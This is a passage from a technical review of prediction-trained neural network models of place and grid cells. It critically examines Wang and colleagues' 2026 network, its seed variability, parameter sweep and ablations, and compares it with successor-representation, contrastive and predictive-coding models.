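Wang and colleagues sort units by their rate maps, which they compute during training as a running average over roughly the last 200 updates. They first exclude units that are nearly silent or carry little information about position. A remaining unit counts as place-like if it has fewer than three firing fields and the largest field contains at least 35% of the unit's activity. Grid-like units must have a grid score above 0.3 and meet the extra conditions described earlier.

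In the main run, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like. The place-like units were in both halves of the network, while most of the grid-like ones were in the free population. Wang and colleagues also trained the network with ten random seeds and tried four other ways of dividing the 2,048 units.

| Input-driven / free units | Place-like | Grid-like |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 / 1,024, main run | 307 | 58 |
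| 1,024 / 1,024, ten seeds (mean ± s.d.) | 299.4 ± 4.9 | 30.0 ± 19.2 |
| 512 / 1,536 | 263 | 68 |
| 768 / 1,280 | 302 | 43 |
| 1,280 / 768 | 307 | 94 |
| 1,536 / 512 | 313 | 12 |

The number of place-like units barely changes between seeds, but the number of grid-like units has a standard deviation almost two thirds as large as its mean. The main run had nearly twice the average number of grid-like units. This variation makes single runs hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 12 grid-like units in the last row may reflect a shortage of free units. But 12 is within one standard deviation of the average for the equal split, and the run with 768 free units had the most grid-like units.

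Wang and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the grid score itself, and there is some reason to agree. The grid-like units had an average spacing of 25.6 cm, so a perfect lattice would have about 85 fields in the arena. Wang and colleagues compute the score from a circle of the autocorrelogram with a radius of 60 bins. If the bins are 1 cm wide, as the smoothing procedure implies, this circle includes 18 peaks around the centre instead of the usual six. A lattice that slowly bends or rotates across the floor could look regular in any one area and still score too low to count as a grid. This may partly explain why the count rose to 542 at the looser threshold of 0.1.

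A looser threshold also admits more units by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues treat counts based on the grid score alone as an upper limit, because some maps with high scores have no repeating pattern. Even at a threshold of 0.27, close to the one in the main analysis, 5% of Wills and colleagues' scrambled recordings would have passed. At that rate, about 100 of 2,048 units would pass by chance, more than Wang and colleagues found in their main run. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues' extra conditions and larger circle should lower the chance rate. A version of the network without Dale's law is a better baseline, since it had irregular spatial patterns and only three of its units passed. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the number of grid-like units in the main run, but it would be useful to know how many smoothed random maps pass all the criteria.

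Wang and colleagues describe the grid-like units as a single module because they all had similar spacings, whereas animals have several modules. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, thousands of neurons cover the phases of one biological module, whereas a network with about 30 grid-like units can sample those phases only sparsely. Similar spacing also doesn't guarantee the shared orientation of a true module, as the feedforward network of Pettersen and colleagues showed.

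Wang and colleagues suggest that several modules might appear with more layers, or with an added pressure to represent space efficiently. The comparison of losses by Dorrell's group suggests that a loss that saturates might also produce them. The network's squared error on a linear read-out is closer to the linear measure that gave only one module in that comparison, although the network's read-out doesn't connect directly to the free units.

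### A sweep of 1,000 settings

To test how much the result depends on the settings, Wang and colleagues tried ten values each of the decay rate α (0.1 to 1), the noise level σ_n (0 to 0.45), and the masked fraction (0 to 90%), which gave 1,000 networks. They counted grid-like units at the looser threshold of 0.1.

Place-like units appeared at nearly all settings. Grid-like units appeared mainly at higher noise levels and depended less on the decay rate. At high masking fractions, grid-like units did not appear, and place-like units spread into the free population. Wang and colleagues say the sweep shows that the two codes coexist across 1,000 training configurations. This claim is too strong, because grid-like units were missing from part of the range.

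Each setting had only one network, with its own random seed. The grid count varies so much between seeds that the result at any single setting means little. The overall trends are more reliable because the average for each parameter value covers 100 networks.

The paper's main text gives the training length of these networks as 20,000 steps, but the supplement gives 200,000 updates. Place-like units appear earlier in training than grid-like ones, so if the shorter figure is correct, some networks that seem to lack grids may not have developed them yet. The figures also differ for a simulation of two rooms, where the main text gives phases of 60,000, 60,000 and 80,000 steps and the supplement gives 100,000 for each.

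A bigger problem is that the sweep stops at a noise level of 0.45, while the default is 0.8. Grid-like units became more common as noise increased, and that trend plausibly continues up to 0.8. But the sweep can't show how sensitive the main result is to small changes around the settings that produced it. The ten seeds and the four alternative splits are more direct evidence of robustness. They suggest that the network reliably develops some periodic units, but that the number forming a good lattice is unpredictable.

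### What happened when parts were removed

Wang and colleagues also changed individual parts of the model and kept the other settings the same.

| Change | Grid-like units | Place-like units |
|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 58 | 307 |
| No Dale's law | 3 | Not stated |
| Trainable offset b | 0 | Still present |
| Motion given as a direction in the room | Still present | Still present |
| No motion input | Still present | Still present |

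Without Dale's law, most of the remaining periodic units had irregular peaks or stripes, much like those in the failed attempt to join two models. The drop from 58 to 3 started from an unusually high count, and 3 is about 1.4 standard deviations below the average of 30 over ten seeds. Measuring the size of the effect would require several seeds without Dale's law, but the change in the patterns makes a real effect likely.

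The second change made the offset b trainable. Wang and colleagues had fixed it at zero because a trainable offset can reduce every unit's activity by a set amount, whatever the rest of the network is doing. With b at zero, the network has to rely more on its inhibitory units, which respond to the activity around them. The loss of grid-like units suggests that this inhibitory feedback is important. However, a unit also counted as grid-like only if its average firing rate was above 0.1 Hz, and a negative offset lowers firing rates. It would help to know how many units failed because they were too quiet and how many because they had no lattice.

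Inhibition can produce lattices from smooth random inputs even without a prediction task. *Learning place cells, grid cells and invariances with excitatory and inhibitory plasticity* (Weber and Sprekeler, 2018) simulated a single neuron with excitatory and inhibitory inputs. Excitatory connections grew stronger when the input and the neuron were active together, and inhibitory connections adjusted to keep the neuron firing near 1 Hz. When the inhibitory inputs varied more smoothly across space than the excitatory ones, a ring of inhibition formed around each firing field. The next field could form only outside this ring, and such fields pack most closely on a floor in a hexagonal lattice.

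In one version, the inputs were random smooth functions of position, much like the sensory channels of Wang and colleagues. Over ten hours of simulated exploration, the share of neurons with a positive grid score rose from 16% to 68%. A positive score is a very lenient test, and many of the lattices were distorted. The grids also disappeared without Dale's law, which could mean that the lattice comes mainly from the interaction of excitation and inhibition and less from prediction.

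The two models differ in that Weber and Sprekeler chose smoother inhibitory inputs and gave their neuron no recurrent connections. But Puhlmann, Weber and Sprekeler (2017), in *Learning grid cells in recurrent neural networks*, proposed that recurrent processing could broaden the inhibition without the modeller building this in. One could check whether the inhibitory units in Wang and colleagues' network have broader spatial tuning than the excitatory ones, and whether grid spacing increases with that breadth.

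The ablations can't separate the two explanations, because all of them kept the prediction loss. A more informative control would keep Dale's law, the noise and the fixed offset, but train the network to reconstruct the current observation instead of the next one. If the lattices remained, forward prediction would not be their cause.

The results for the motion input are easier to explain. Successive observations overlap heavily, so the difference between them shows which way the animal moved and how far. Its path is also smooth, so the next step is fairly predictable from the last few. Grid-like units can therefore form without a separate motion signal. This helps a theory of how animals learn, because the theory doesn't have to assume they receive velocities along axes fixed to the room. But the grid-like units in this network may only be following changes in the sensory input rather than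 adding up self-motion signals.

### Correcting an observation and moving to the next one

Wang and colleagues explain the two kinds of unit by dividing prediction into two problems. The observation changes smoothly with the animal's two coordinates on the floor, so the complete observations from all places in the arena form a two-dimensional surface within the 1,024-dimensional space of possible inputs. Masking moves an observation off this surface. To predict well, the network has to bring the observation back to the surface and then move it along the surface to the point that corresponds to the animal's next position.

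The correction must be local, so that a damaged observation from one corner of the arena returns to the part of the surface that represents that corner. Any other correction would give the wrong location for the animal. Wang and colleagues argue that this requires many small basins of attraction, each drawing in damaged versions of the observations from one area. Units that take part in one basin fire in one area of the floor, like place cells.

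To predict the next observation, the network has to combine the current position with the animal's movement. This is simplest with local coordinates that update by the same rule everywhere. Wang and colleagues interpret the grid-like units as such a coordinate system. In their account, the updated coordinates feed back to the place-like units, which then supply the predicted sensations.

This account fits the effect of masking. As the masked fraction rises, correction becomes a larger part of the task, and place-like units replace the grid-like ones. Masking can't be the only reason for place-like units, though, because they also formed in the two-room simulation, which had no masking. The noise added to the units' activity may be enough to require correction.

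A simple calculation may partly explain why place-like units are so much more reliable, appearing first and in steady numbers. If a network merely copied its masked input as its prediction, the masked values would account for 82% to 95% of its squared error for a 2 cm step at the default settings, depending on how smooth the channel is. The animal's movement would account for the rest. At first, the network can therefore reduce its loss far more by learning to fill in missing values than by learning to predict movement. Once it can fill in the missing values, movement accounts for more of the remaining error.

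The account does not explain why the coordinates should repeat at all, why they should form a triangular lattice, or why its spacing should be about 26 cm. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* points out that place cells are easy to update too, and that their only drawback is the number of cells they require. In this arena, the 1,024 free units could provide one place cell for every 7 × 7 cm patch, which is about as fine as the detail in the observations, so it isn't clear that the network has too few units for a place code.

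Silencing units would test whether the grid-like ones act as a coordinate system. If they do, silencing them should worsen predictions mainly when the animal moves, and more so at higher speeds. Silencing place-like units should worsen predictions most when much of the observation is masked. The test is needed because a high grid score doesn't show what a unit contributes, as Schøyen and colleagues found when they silenced units in their path-integrating network.

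## Other prediction objectives and the codes they produce

Wang and colleagues' 2026 network is one of many models that learn by prediction, but these models predict different things. Some output the next observation, some output how often the animal will visit each place, and others output their own next internal code. Two models whose papers have "predictive coding" in the title output place-cell activity or the animal's pose. Networks that predict observations usually develop place-like units. Hexagonal units have mostly appeared when the training or architecture also supplied positions or a rule for how successive places are connected.

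### Reconstructing the present and predicting the next input

A network can develop place-like units without predicting the future. The 2024 model of Wang and colleagues fills in masked observations while limiting its total activity. It has to output only the current observation, and it receives no motion signal. In a typical run, about 10% of the units were active. About 80% of those scored above 5 on a standard measure of how much a unit's firing reveals about position, while the sensory channels averaged 0.29.

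In their geometric explanation, a unit becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs crosses a threshold, so a flat boundary divides the observations that activate it from those that don't. The observations from one room form a curved surface, and a boundary that passes through a bulge in this surface cuts off a small patch. Neighbouring places have similar observations, so the patch corresponds to one area of floor. Such units help with reconstruction because each adds its sensory pattern only where that pattern belongs. A unit whose activity rose steadily across the room would add the same pattern almost everywhere.

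This argument does not involve the next time step, and Wang and colleagues predict that place fields would form even without recurrent connections. Place-like units in a predictive network are therefore weak evidence that prediction produced them. But the 2024 network can't serve as the reconstruction control for the 2026 one because it did not follow Dale's law.

In *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared networks of the same design trained to output either the current input x(t) or the next input x(t+1). The simulated animal ran in straight lines across a square arena and turned at random when it hit a wall. The inputs were nonlinear mixtures of the animal's direction, the distance it had run and its distance from the nearest wall. A penalty kept the units' activity sparse.

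Under both targets, the units carried more information about location than the inputs did. They carried significantly more with the next-input target (p < 0.001 over ten networks), even when Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. Forward prediction seems to sharpen spatial tuning without being necessary for it. However, the inputs already included a path-integrated distance, so the network did not have to learn to compute it.

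Another of their simulations connects prediction to older models of grid cells. The simulated animal ran round a circular track at constant speed, and each input was a bell-shaped bump of activity at one location. After training, units with neighbouring fields excited one another and units with more distant fields inhibited one another. Modellers had wired this centre-surround pattern into attractor models by hand, but here the network learned it by predicting a sequence. However, the inputs were already place cells, and a one-dimensional track can't show whether the same process would select a hexagonal lattice in two dimensions.

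Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Recanatesi and colleagues, which predicted the next observation from the current one and the animal's action. Its internal activity became compressed, varying along far fewer dimensions than its inputs, and some of its units were localised. Recanatesi and colleagues attributed this to the action signal, but Chen and colleagues found similar compression without that signal, as long as the inputs were redundant.

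### Predicting several steps ahead

A network can have many place-like units even if the distances between its codes don't match distances on the floor. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation*, Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to predict what a simulated animal would see. The animal moved through a world of coloured tiles and saw the 7 × 7 block in front of it (see the diagram in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Replaying the past, predicting the future*, 2025). The basic version of the network received the current view and the animal's action and predicted the next view.

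Every form of prediction tested produced spatially tuned units, according to *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*, a fuller account of the work. A continuous attractor that reflected the layout of the environment formed only when the network had recurrent connections, received the animal's head direction, and had to predict a sequence of several observations. Only these networks could generate realistic paths without sensory input, much as the hippocampus does when it replays sequences of places during rest.

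The size of the view may explain why predicting one step ahead was not enough. When the animal moves one tile forward, 42 of the 49 tiles in its next view are already visible, so the network can predict most of that view by shifting the current one. After seven steps forward, none of the original tiles remain in view. Predicting that view requires information about what lies beyond the current one, and therefore a memory of how separate views fit together.

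Changing the animal's movements can also change the code while the loss stays the same. Abrate, Muessig and colleagues (2026), in *From Movement to Cognitive Maps*, gave a network of 500 units an image of 32 × 16 pixels, the animal's velocity and its rotational speed. The network had to predict the image one second ahead, and the loss was the average absolute difference between pixels. Abrate and colleagues first trained it on paths that imitated the crawling of very young rats, then on paths typical of walking, running and adult movement.

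As the movements matured, units developed place and head-direction tuning, and distances in the code became more correlated with distances on the floor. A network trained only on crawling paths, for the same total amount of training, failed to develop a spatial code. Crawling changes the view very little from one frame to the next, so Abrate and colleagues also tried crawling paths with up to three seconds between frames. Successive images then differed about as much as they did for adults, but the spatial code was still weaker, so the amount of visual change per step can't explain the whole effect.

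This model included grid cells only as an input. In one variant, Abrate and colleagues reset the hidden state every 90 steps using the activity of 25 artificial grid cells. The model's share of purely spatial place cells reached the level recorded in adult rats only with this input.

### New sensations in a familiar structure

In the models so far, the network could rely on the sensations of one environment. *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* (2018) changed the sensations between environments but kept the structure. Its model is an early version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. An agent moves between the nodes of a graph and has to predict the observation at the next node from its observations and actions, without being given the graph.

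Suppose an agent enters a new environment and takes one step each east, north, west and south, which returns it to its starting node. If observations are assigned to nodes at random, the agent can't use neighbouring observations to predict the one there. It has to retrieve the right memory, which it can do only if its internal code has also returned to its starting value. The task therefore rewards a code that depends on position and not on route, a property that Schaeffer and colleagues enforced with their path invariance loss.

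The model has one layer for position in the structure and another that links position to sensation. A fast Hebbian memory, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, stores these links. The first layer developed grid cells and banded cells, while the second developed place cells whose fields changed between environments. When the agent tended to move differently, the first layer developed other cell types, including cells that fired at a certain distance and direction from any object.

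This model learns by sensory prediction, but its architecture helps. The position layer has a separate transition for each action, so the same movement applies the same operation at every node. Gao and colleagues built a similar rule into their motion matrices. The grid cells are therefore evidence for sensory prediction combined with this rule, but they don't show that prediction would have produced the rule.

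### Predicting future occupancy

The successor representation has a different target: how often the animal will visit each place in the future. Divide the floor into separate places, and let T(i, j) be the probability of moving from place i to place j in one step. The successor representation is the matrix

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. Each entry M(i, j) is the expected future occupancy of place j when the animal is now at i, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* defines it. With γ = 0.9, a certain visit five steps from now adds 0.59 to the entry, and one ten steps from now adds 0.35. A unit that represents one column of M is most active at place j and less active further away, so it resembles a place cell.

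A network can learn M without knowing T. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, the researchers describe the animal's current state by a list of features φ(s), and the network outputs ψ(s) = Mφ(s). After each step, the matrix changes by

ΔM = η [φ(s_t) + γψ(s_{t+1}) − ψ(s_t)] φ(s_t)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. The output at time t thus has to match the present features plus γ times the network's own output one step later. The choice of features matters a great deal. The researchers used place-like features and rats' recorded paths, and got units whose fields extended along walls and into corners, like those of neurons in the subiculum, an output region of the hippocampus.

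According to *Neural network based successor representations to form cognitive maps of space*, Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2017 that each grid cell corresponds to one eigenvector of the successor representation matrix M, a pattern over places that M rescales without changing its shape. That paper trained a network to learn M and plotted its first 30 eigenvectors. The patterns were periodic, had various orientations, and became finer as the eigenvalues fell.

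A simple random walk shows why eigenvectors like these are periodic but mostly not hexagonal. T and M have the same eigenvectors. Far from any walls, if each step has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation d along each axis, the eigenvectors are plane waves, and a wave of frequency k has the eigenvalue

1 / (1 − γ exp(−d²k²/2)).

With γ = 0.9 and d = 2 cm, the value is 9.8 for a wave with a period of 200 cm, 7.0 for 40 cm and 3.8 for 20 cm. It falls steadily as frequency increases, so there is no preferred period, as with a Gaussian place-cell target.

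In a square room with reflecting walls, the eigenvectors can be written as

cos(mπx/L) cos(nπy/L),

where L is the room's width and m and n are whole numbers. These patterns are stripes when m or n is zero and rectangular arrays of peaks otherwise. Patterns with equal eigenvalues can also mix, but an exact hexagonal lattice would need three wave vectors that form an equilateral triangle. No equilateral triangle has all its corners on a square lattice, so none of the eigenvectors, or their permitted mixtures, can be exactly hexagonal. At best, some finer patterns come close.

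Changing the assumed connections between places can remove this obstacle. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* used hexagonal graphs that wrapped round into a torus and obtained hexagonal eigenvectors. The available waves on such a graph do include equilateral triangles, so the hexagons reflect the symmetry of the graph that the modeller chose. When the researchers added boundaries and made the agent prefer to stay near them, patterns like those of border cells also appeared.

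A model can also avoid dividing space into a grid of separate places. In *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, de Cothi and Barry (2020) used boundary vector cells, which fire when a wall lies at a certain distance and direction, as the features. The successor features modelled place cells, and a low-dimensional summary of them modelled grid cells. The model accounts for several effects of stretching a room or inserting a barrier, because these changes alter the inputs from the walls.

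Even if the patterns were more regular, using one eigenvector per grid cell would not produce a module of shifted copies of one pattern, because each eigenvector has a different pattern. The researchers who plotted the 30 eigenvectors thought the varied orientations matched recordings, but in animals, neighbouring grid cells with similar spacing usually share an orientation.

### Pulling temporal neighbours together

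A network can also learn from the order of its observations without outputting any of them. Gomez, Bowling and colleagues used a contrastive loss on transitions between views (*Representations in the hippocampal-entorhinal system emerge from learning sensory predictions*, preprint, October 2025). The loss makes the network map successive observations to nearby codes. They report units resembling place, grid, band, boundary vector, corner and conjunctive cells.

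Although the title refers to sensory predictions, the contrastive loss compares two codes and requires them to be similar when their views came one after the other. A next-observation loss compares the network's output with a sensation, so neighbouring codes become similar only if that helps with the task. The contrastive loss makes adjacency part of the objective, as Schaeffer and colleagues' path invariance loss does. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted pairs by true position, though, and sorting them by time is more realistic because an animal can do it.

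Using time to choose the dissimilar pairs would cause few errors. If an animal visits all parts of a square arena 2.2 m wide equally, its positions at two random moments are within 5 cm of each other only about 0.16% of the time, so nearly all random pairs are different places. Closeness in time still can't link two visits to a place by different routes, but an encoder that uses only the current view would give both visits the same code if the animal faced the same way. If it faced different ways, the loss can link the different views through moments when the animal turns on the spot.

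*Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (2023) covers a well-studied mathematical relative of such losses, the graph drawing objective. For codes with components g_i, it minimises the average of

‖g(s_t) − g(s_{t+1})‖²

while requiring every component to have the same average square and different components to be uncorrelated. Without this requirement, a constant code would be a perfect solution. The best components are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which states are connected. For a random walk in which every state has the same number of neighbours, these are also eigenvectors of the successor matrix.

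The objective also favours slow patterns. For a wave scaled to an average square of 1, a 2 cm step along the wave changes its value by an average squared amount of 0.004 if the wave repeats every 200 cm and 0.098 if it repeats every 40 cm. Temporal adjacency alone therefore favours the slowest waves that fit in the arena, so something else has to set a shorter period. In the model of Gomez and colleagues, one candidate is the output format, which they based on neural coding in the entorhinal cortex. Retraining the model with a neutral output format would show how much of the grid pattern comes from the contrastive loss.

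### When the target is the next code

Joint-embedding prediction keeps the forward prediction but moves it from sensations to codes. An encoder turns each observation into a code z(t), and a predictor F estimates the next code from the current one and, in some versions, the movement v(t). The loss is

‖F(z(t), v(t)) − z(t+1)‖².

Predicting an observation's code instead of the raw observation lets the network ignore details that are hard to predict and of little use, such as the exact texture of the floor. But the network then produces its own target, so if the encoder gives every observation the same code, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero. Machine-learning researchers call this representational collapse. A network that predicts raw observations can't reduce its loss this way, because the environment determines the target.

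Several methods can prevent collapse. A contrastive term can push the codes of different observations apart, or a variance term can require each part of the code to vary. Another method keeps the encoder and predictor separate and treats the target code as fixed during each update, so training can't simply make the target easier to predict. None of these methods guarantees a spatial code. For example, a recurrent network that only counted time steps would have a varied and perfectly predictable code with no information about place.

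Gao and colleagues' motion loss is of this type. On its own, it failed through a form of collapse when the network could keep every code close to zero. Grid-like patterns appeared when they added the isometry loss, which forces each step to change the code by a definite amount.

The term that prevents collapse may therefore determine much of the geometry. If the network is given the movement, it can predict waves of any frequency equally well, because a given step always rotates a wave's cosine and sine pair by an angle that is fixed for that wave. This is true whether the wave repeats every 20 cm or every 2 m. Prediction alone doesn't favour any period here, so the period depends on the other parts of the loss and on the network.

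### Place cells and poses as targets

In neuroscience, "predictive coding" can also refer to a learning rule. Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, used it to train a network whose target is the activity of artificial place cells, p(t). Their loss at each time step is

‖p(t) − f(W_out g(t))‖² + ‖g(t) − h(W_r ĝ(t−1) + W_in v(t))‖²,

where f and h are activation functions, v(t) is velocity and ĝ(t−1) is the code that the network settled on at the previous step. The first term is the error in the predicted place-cell activity. The second is a prediction error between codes, and the place-cell target prevents it from causing collapse.

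Training alternates between two steps. The network first adjusts g(t) to reduce both errors while its weights stay fixed, then changes each weight in proportion to the error on one side of the connection and the activity on the other. A real synapse could plausibly do this because both quantities are available locally. The usual method, backpropagation through time, has to trace errors back through the network's earlier states.

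The rule worked nearly as well as backpropagation for path integration in a simulated box 1.4 m wide. Tang and colleagues showed that it approximates backpropagation cut off after one time step, with the advantage that the adjusted code ĝ(t−1) carries some information about earlier errors. With one adjustment per step, path integration was as accurate as with the cut-off method. Accuracy improved with more adjustments, up to about 20 per step.

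The hexagons depended on the same ingredients as in Sorscher and colleagues' work. The place-cell target was a difference of softmaxes. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian curves, the network integrated paths just as accurately but lost its hexagonal units. Allowing negative activity made the patterns irregular. A simpler network without movement also developed hexagons, provided that its activity was sparse and non-negative. The learning rule is a more realistic way for a brain to find the weights, but the hexagons still depend on an unrealistic target.

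Tang and colleagues also removed the velocity input. The network then located the animal less accurately than a model that always output the starting position, yet it still developed grid-like units with similar scores. During training, the place-cell activity probably kept the code tied to the animal's position. Tang and colleagues concluded that path integration is not sufficient for grid cells. The Gaussian test shows this, because path integration succeeded there without hexagons. Removing the velocity input shows more directly that path integration isn't necessary.

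Fang and colleagues train a network to predict visual information, but the grid-like units are in the LSTM that predicts the animal's pose from past velocities. A separate stream turns camera images into an overhead map, and the pose estimate aligns this map with the room. Removing the path-integration module made the maps fragmented and distorted, which shows that pose information is useful for visual prediction, but not that visual prediction produces grids.

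Fang and colleagues call the periodic code "the very mechanism" of motion prediction, because grid scores rose during training while position errors fell. But grid scores and accuracy can improve together without one causing the other, and most of the accurate networks in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep had no grids.

### What the hexagonal models share

The models differ in what they must output and in how much spatial structure they receive beyond the observations.

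| Model | Required output | Added spatial structure | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Current observation | None | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Next input | Path-integrated distance | Not reported |
| Levenstein and colleagues | One or more future views | Action and head direction | Not reported |
| Abrate and colleagues | Next image | Velocity and rotation | Supplied in one variant |
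| *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* | Next observation | A transition for each action | Yes |
| Successor representation | Expected future visits | Chosen states or features | Some eigenvectors, depending on the graph |
| Gomez and colleagues | Similar codes for successive views | Adjacency in time | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Place-cell activity | Position, through the target | Yes |
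| Fang and colleagues | Future pose | Position, through the target | Yes |

In this group, the models with grid-like units have a position target, a built-in transition for each action, a chosen graph of places or a loss on neighbouring codes. Non-negative activity is not enough to produce grid-like units. Wang and colleagues' 2024 network and Abrate and colleagues' network both had non-negative units, but the reported result was place cells.

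The lack of reported grid cells is weaker evidence than a search that found none. Several of these studies modelled the hippocampus, so the researchers were looking for place cells and may not have calculated grid scores. Wang and colleagues did look for lattices when they connected their 2024 model to a velocity-driven network, but found stripes and irregular peaks instead.

Their 2026 network is the exception, since it developed grid-like units without a position target or a loss on neighbouring codes. It also obeyed Dale's law, had strong noise and lacked a trainable offset. Adding these three features to the network of Abrate and colleagues, which has more realistic visual input, would test whether the features produce lattices in other networks that predict their next observation.

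## Whether prediction supplies the geometric constraints

Wang and colleagues reason that, because neighbouring places produce similar sensations, training a network to predict its next observation implicitly encourages related codes for them. They suggest that this could account for two constraints that other models impose: contrastive losses on nearby positions, and the preservation of local distances and angles.

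"Related" is a loose word here. It could refer to any of four properties, which existing models obtain in different ways:

- Continuity: a short step changes the code only slightly. the path invariance loss promotes this.
- Distinct codes for distinct places: this is the aim of the separation loss.
- Equal change in all directions: isometry losses enforce this.
- One update rule valid everywhere: a given movement applies the same operation to the code wherever the animal starts. Gao and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues built this into their networks.

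Neighbouring places produce similar sensations, which is a good reason to expect continuity. There is also good reason to expect distinct codes, because different sensations must be predicted at different places. Neither is an obvious reason to expect the other two properties.

### The geometry of the simulated sensations

Some of the geometry is in the input before any training. Because the sensory channels are smoothed noise, one can calculate how quickly they change with distance. For a channel with variance V, smoothed over a width σ, the expected squared difference between its values at two points a distance d apart is

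2V(1 − exp(−d²/4σ²)).

With σ = 10 cm, this gives:

| Distance | Expected squared difference | Typical difference per cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.02V | 0.071√V |
| 5 cm | 0.12V | 0.070√V |
| 10 cm | 0.44V | 0.067√V |
| 20 cm | 1.26V | 0.056√V |
| 40 cm | 1.96V | 0.035√V |

The last column is the square root of the middle column, divided by distance. It is almost constant up to about 10 cm, so the typical difference is nearly proportional to distance over that range. At larger distances, the typical difference levels off, much as code distance did in Schaeffer and colleagues' network.

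These are averages over many random channels. A single channel changes quickly along its slope and hardly at all across it, but the slopes of 1,024 independent channels point in all directions, so the differences between directions largely average out. If all the channels have the same variance, the whole observation at a typical point away from the walls changes only about 4% faster in its fastest direction than in its slowest. The sensations are therefore close to locally isometric, with a scale of about 2.8√V per cm.

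This is not true near the walls, because the smoothing leaves out points behind a wall and so flattens each channel in the direction perpendicular to the wall. For a channel with σ = 10 cm, a short step towards a long straight wall 5 cm away changes the value about 0.6 times as much as a step of the same length along the wall. This flattening might contribute to the distorted lattices that Wang and colleagues saw near the boundaries, though the simulated animal also moves differently there.

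In most of the arena, a network that only passed on its input would have continuous, distinct and nearly isometric codes. If the trained code is isometric, its isometry might therefore come from the simulated world rather than from prediction. The modeller has still decided that similarity should depend on physical distance, equally in every direction, but has built that decision into the data instead of the loss. In a real environment, by contrast, the view changes quickly when an animal passes a nearby object and slowly when it is in the open.

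### What accurate prediction requires of the code

The output of Wang and colleagues' network is a linear readout, ô = Ch, where h is the state of the input-driven half and C is a matrix of weights. Suppose the network predicts perfectly at two moments, with states h and h′, and the next observations are o and o′. Then o − o′ = C(h − h′). A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor ‖C‖, its norm, so

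‖h − h′‖ ≥ ‖o − o′‖ / ‖C‖.

If the predictions are imperfect, the lengths of the two errors must be subtracted from ‖o − o′‖. With equal variances in all channels, the bound is about 5.5√V/‖C‖ for next positions 2 cm apart and 38√V/‖C‖ for next positions 20 cm apart. Accurate prediction therefore requires distinct codes for places that look different.

The cost of failing to separate two places also has a familiar form. If the network gives two equally common states the same code, its best prediction is halfway between the two next observations. The expected squared error per channel is then

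½V(1 − exp(−d²/4σ²)).

For σ = 10 cm, this is 0.005V at 2 cm and 0.32V at 20 cm. It varies with distance exactly as the weight χ = 1 − exp(−d²/2l²) does in Dorrell and colleagues' separation loss, with l = √2σ. In this arena, l would be between 8.5 and 17 cm, depending on the channel. This match is the best support for the idea that prediction can replace a separation loss.

The match is only partial, because Dorrell and colleagues also penalise codes that are similar but not identical. A linear readout can distinguish similar codes if its weights are large enough. But large weights also amplify noise in the network's activity, so the noise favours well-separated codes during training.

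The bound is one-sided. Training can change C as well as the code, so the prediction loss doesn't fix the code's scale. Suppose that, within a small patch of floor, one part of the code is proportional to the animal's east-west position and another to its north-south position. Multiplying the second part by ten and dividing its readout weights by ten leaves every prediction the same, but the code now changes ten times as much with each northward step. Activity that doesn't affect C's output can vary by any amount. Noise and limits on the weights may make some of these solutions easier to reach than others, but the prediction loss doesn't require the code to change equally in all directions.

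Prediction doesn't strictly require continuity either. Continuity comes mainly from the smooth input and the update rule, which carries half of the old state into the next step at the default α = 0.5.

Next-observation prediction works against path invariance, one of the constraints it is supposed to supply. If an animal passes through the same place twice in opposite directions, its positions 2 cm later are 4 cm apart, and the network has to predict different observations for them. The network's two states at the shared place must therefore differ by at least 11√V/‖C‖, about twice the minimum for positions 2 cm apart on the same heading. Schaeffer and colleagues' path invariance loss would penalise this difference. At best, prediction can produce a code that depends on both position and direction of travel. A rate map doesn't show the dependence on direction because it averages over visits.

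All of this applies to the input-driven half of the network, but most of the grid-like units are in the free half. The free half could have any geometry, or even a constant code, as long as the other half predicted well. The argument from similar sensations is therefore least direct for the units it is meant to explain.

### Lattices and isometry are different things

Removing Dale's law or making the offset trainable left few or no grid-like units, although the prediction task and the sensations stayed the same. The objective alone is therefore not enough to produce lattices. Those networks may still have kept the geometry of their codes because, as with an isometry loss, mixing the activities of different units can leave every distance between codes unchanged.

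Grid-like firing does not establish isometry either. If the lattices of a group of grid cells all coincide, a very short step changes no cell's activity at a shared peak but changes every cell's activity on the slope between peaks. The scale of the code then varies from zero to its maximum within a few centimetres, even though every cell has a perfect grid score. The scale evens out only when the cells' phases cover the lattice evenly, and the phases of the few grid-like units in Wang and colleagues' networks may not do so.

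In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu and colleagues distinguish between the shape and metric of the surface on which the codes lie, the distances between codes in the space of neural activity, and the distances that a decoder recovers. Isometry losses act on the distances between codes, while the prediction loss acts on what the decoder recovers. The true observations in Wang and colleagues' arena are nearly isometric to the floor, so any accurate network's predictions will be too, however its internal code is arranged. For the same reason, an accurate readout of position is not evidence of an isometric code.

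### Distances in other prediction-trained networks

No study of a next-observation network seems to have measured how its code changes per centimetre in each direction. Several have measured related properties.

The closest match in training is Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*. Their network predicted the next image from a sequence of past images as an agent walked through a Minecraft world of 40 × 65 units, with a forest, a river and a cave. They then compared distances between codes with distances on the ground, for pairs of moments up to 100 steps apart. The best description they give is logarithmic:

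‖z − z′‖ = a log‖x − x′‖ + b,
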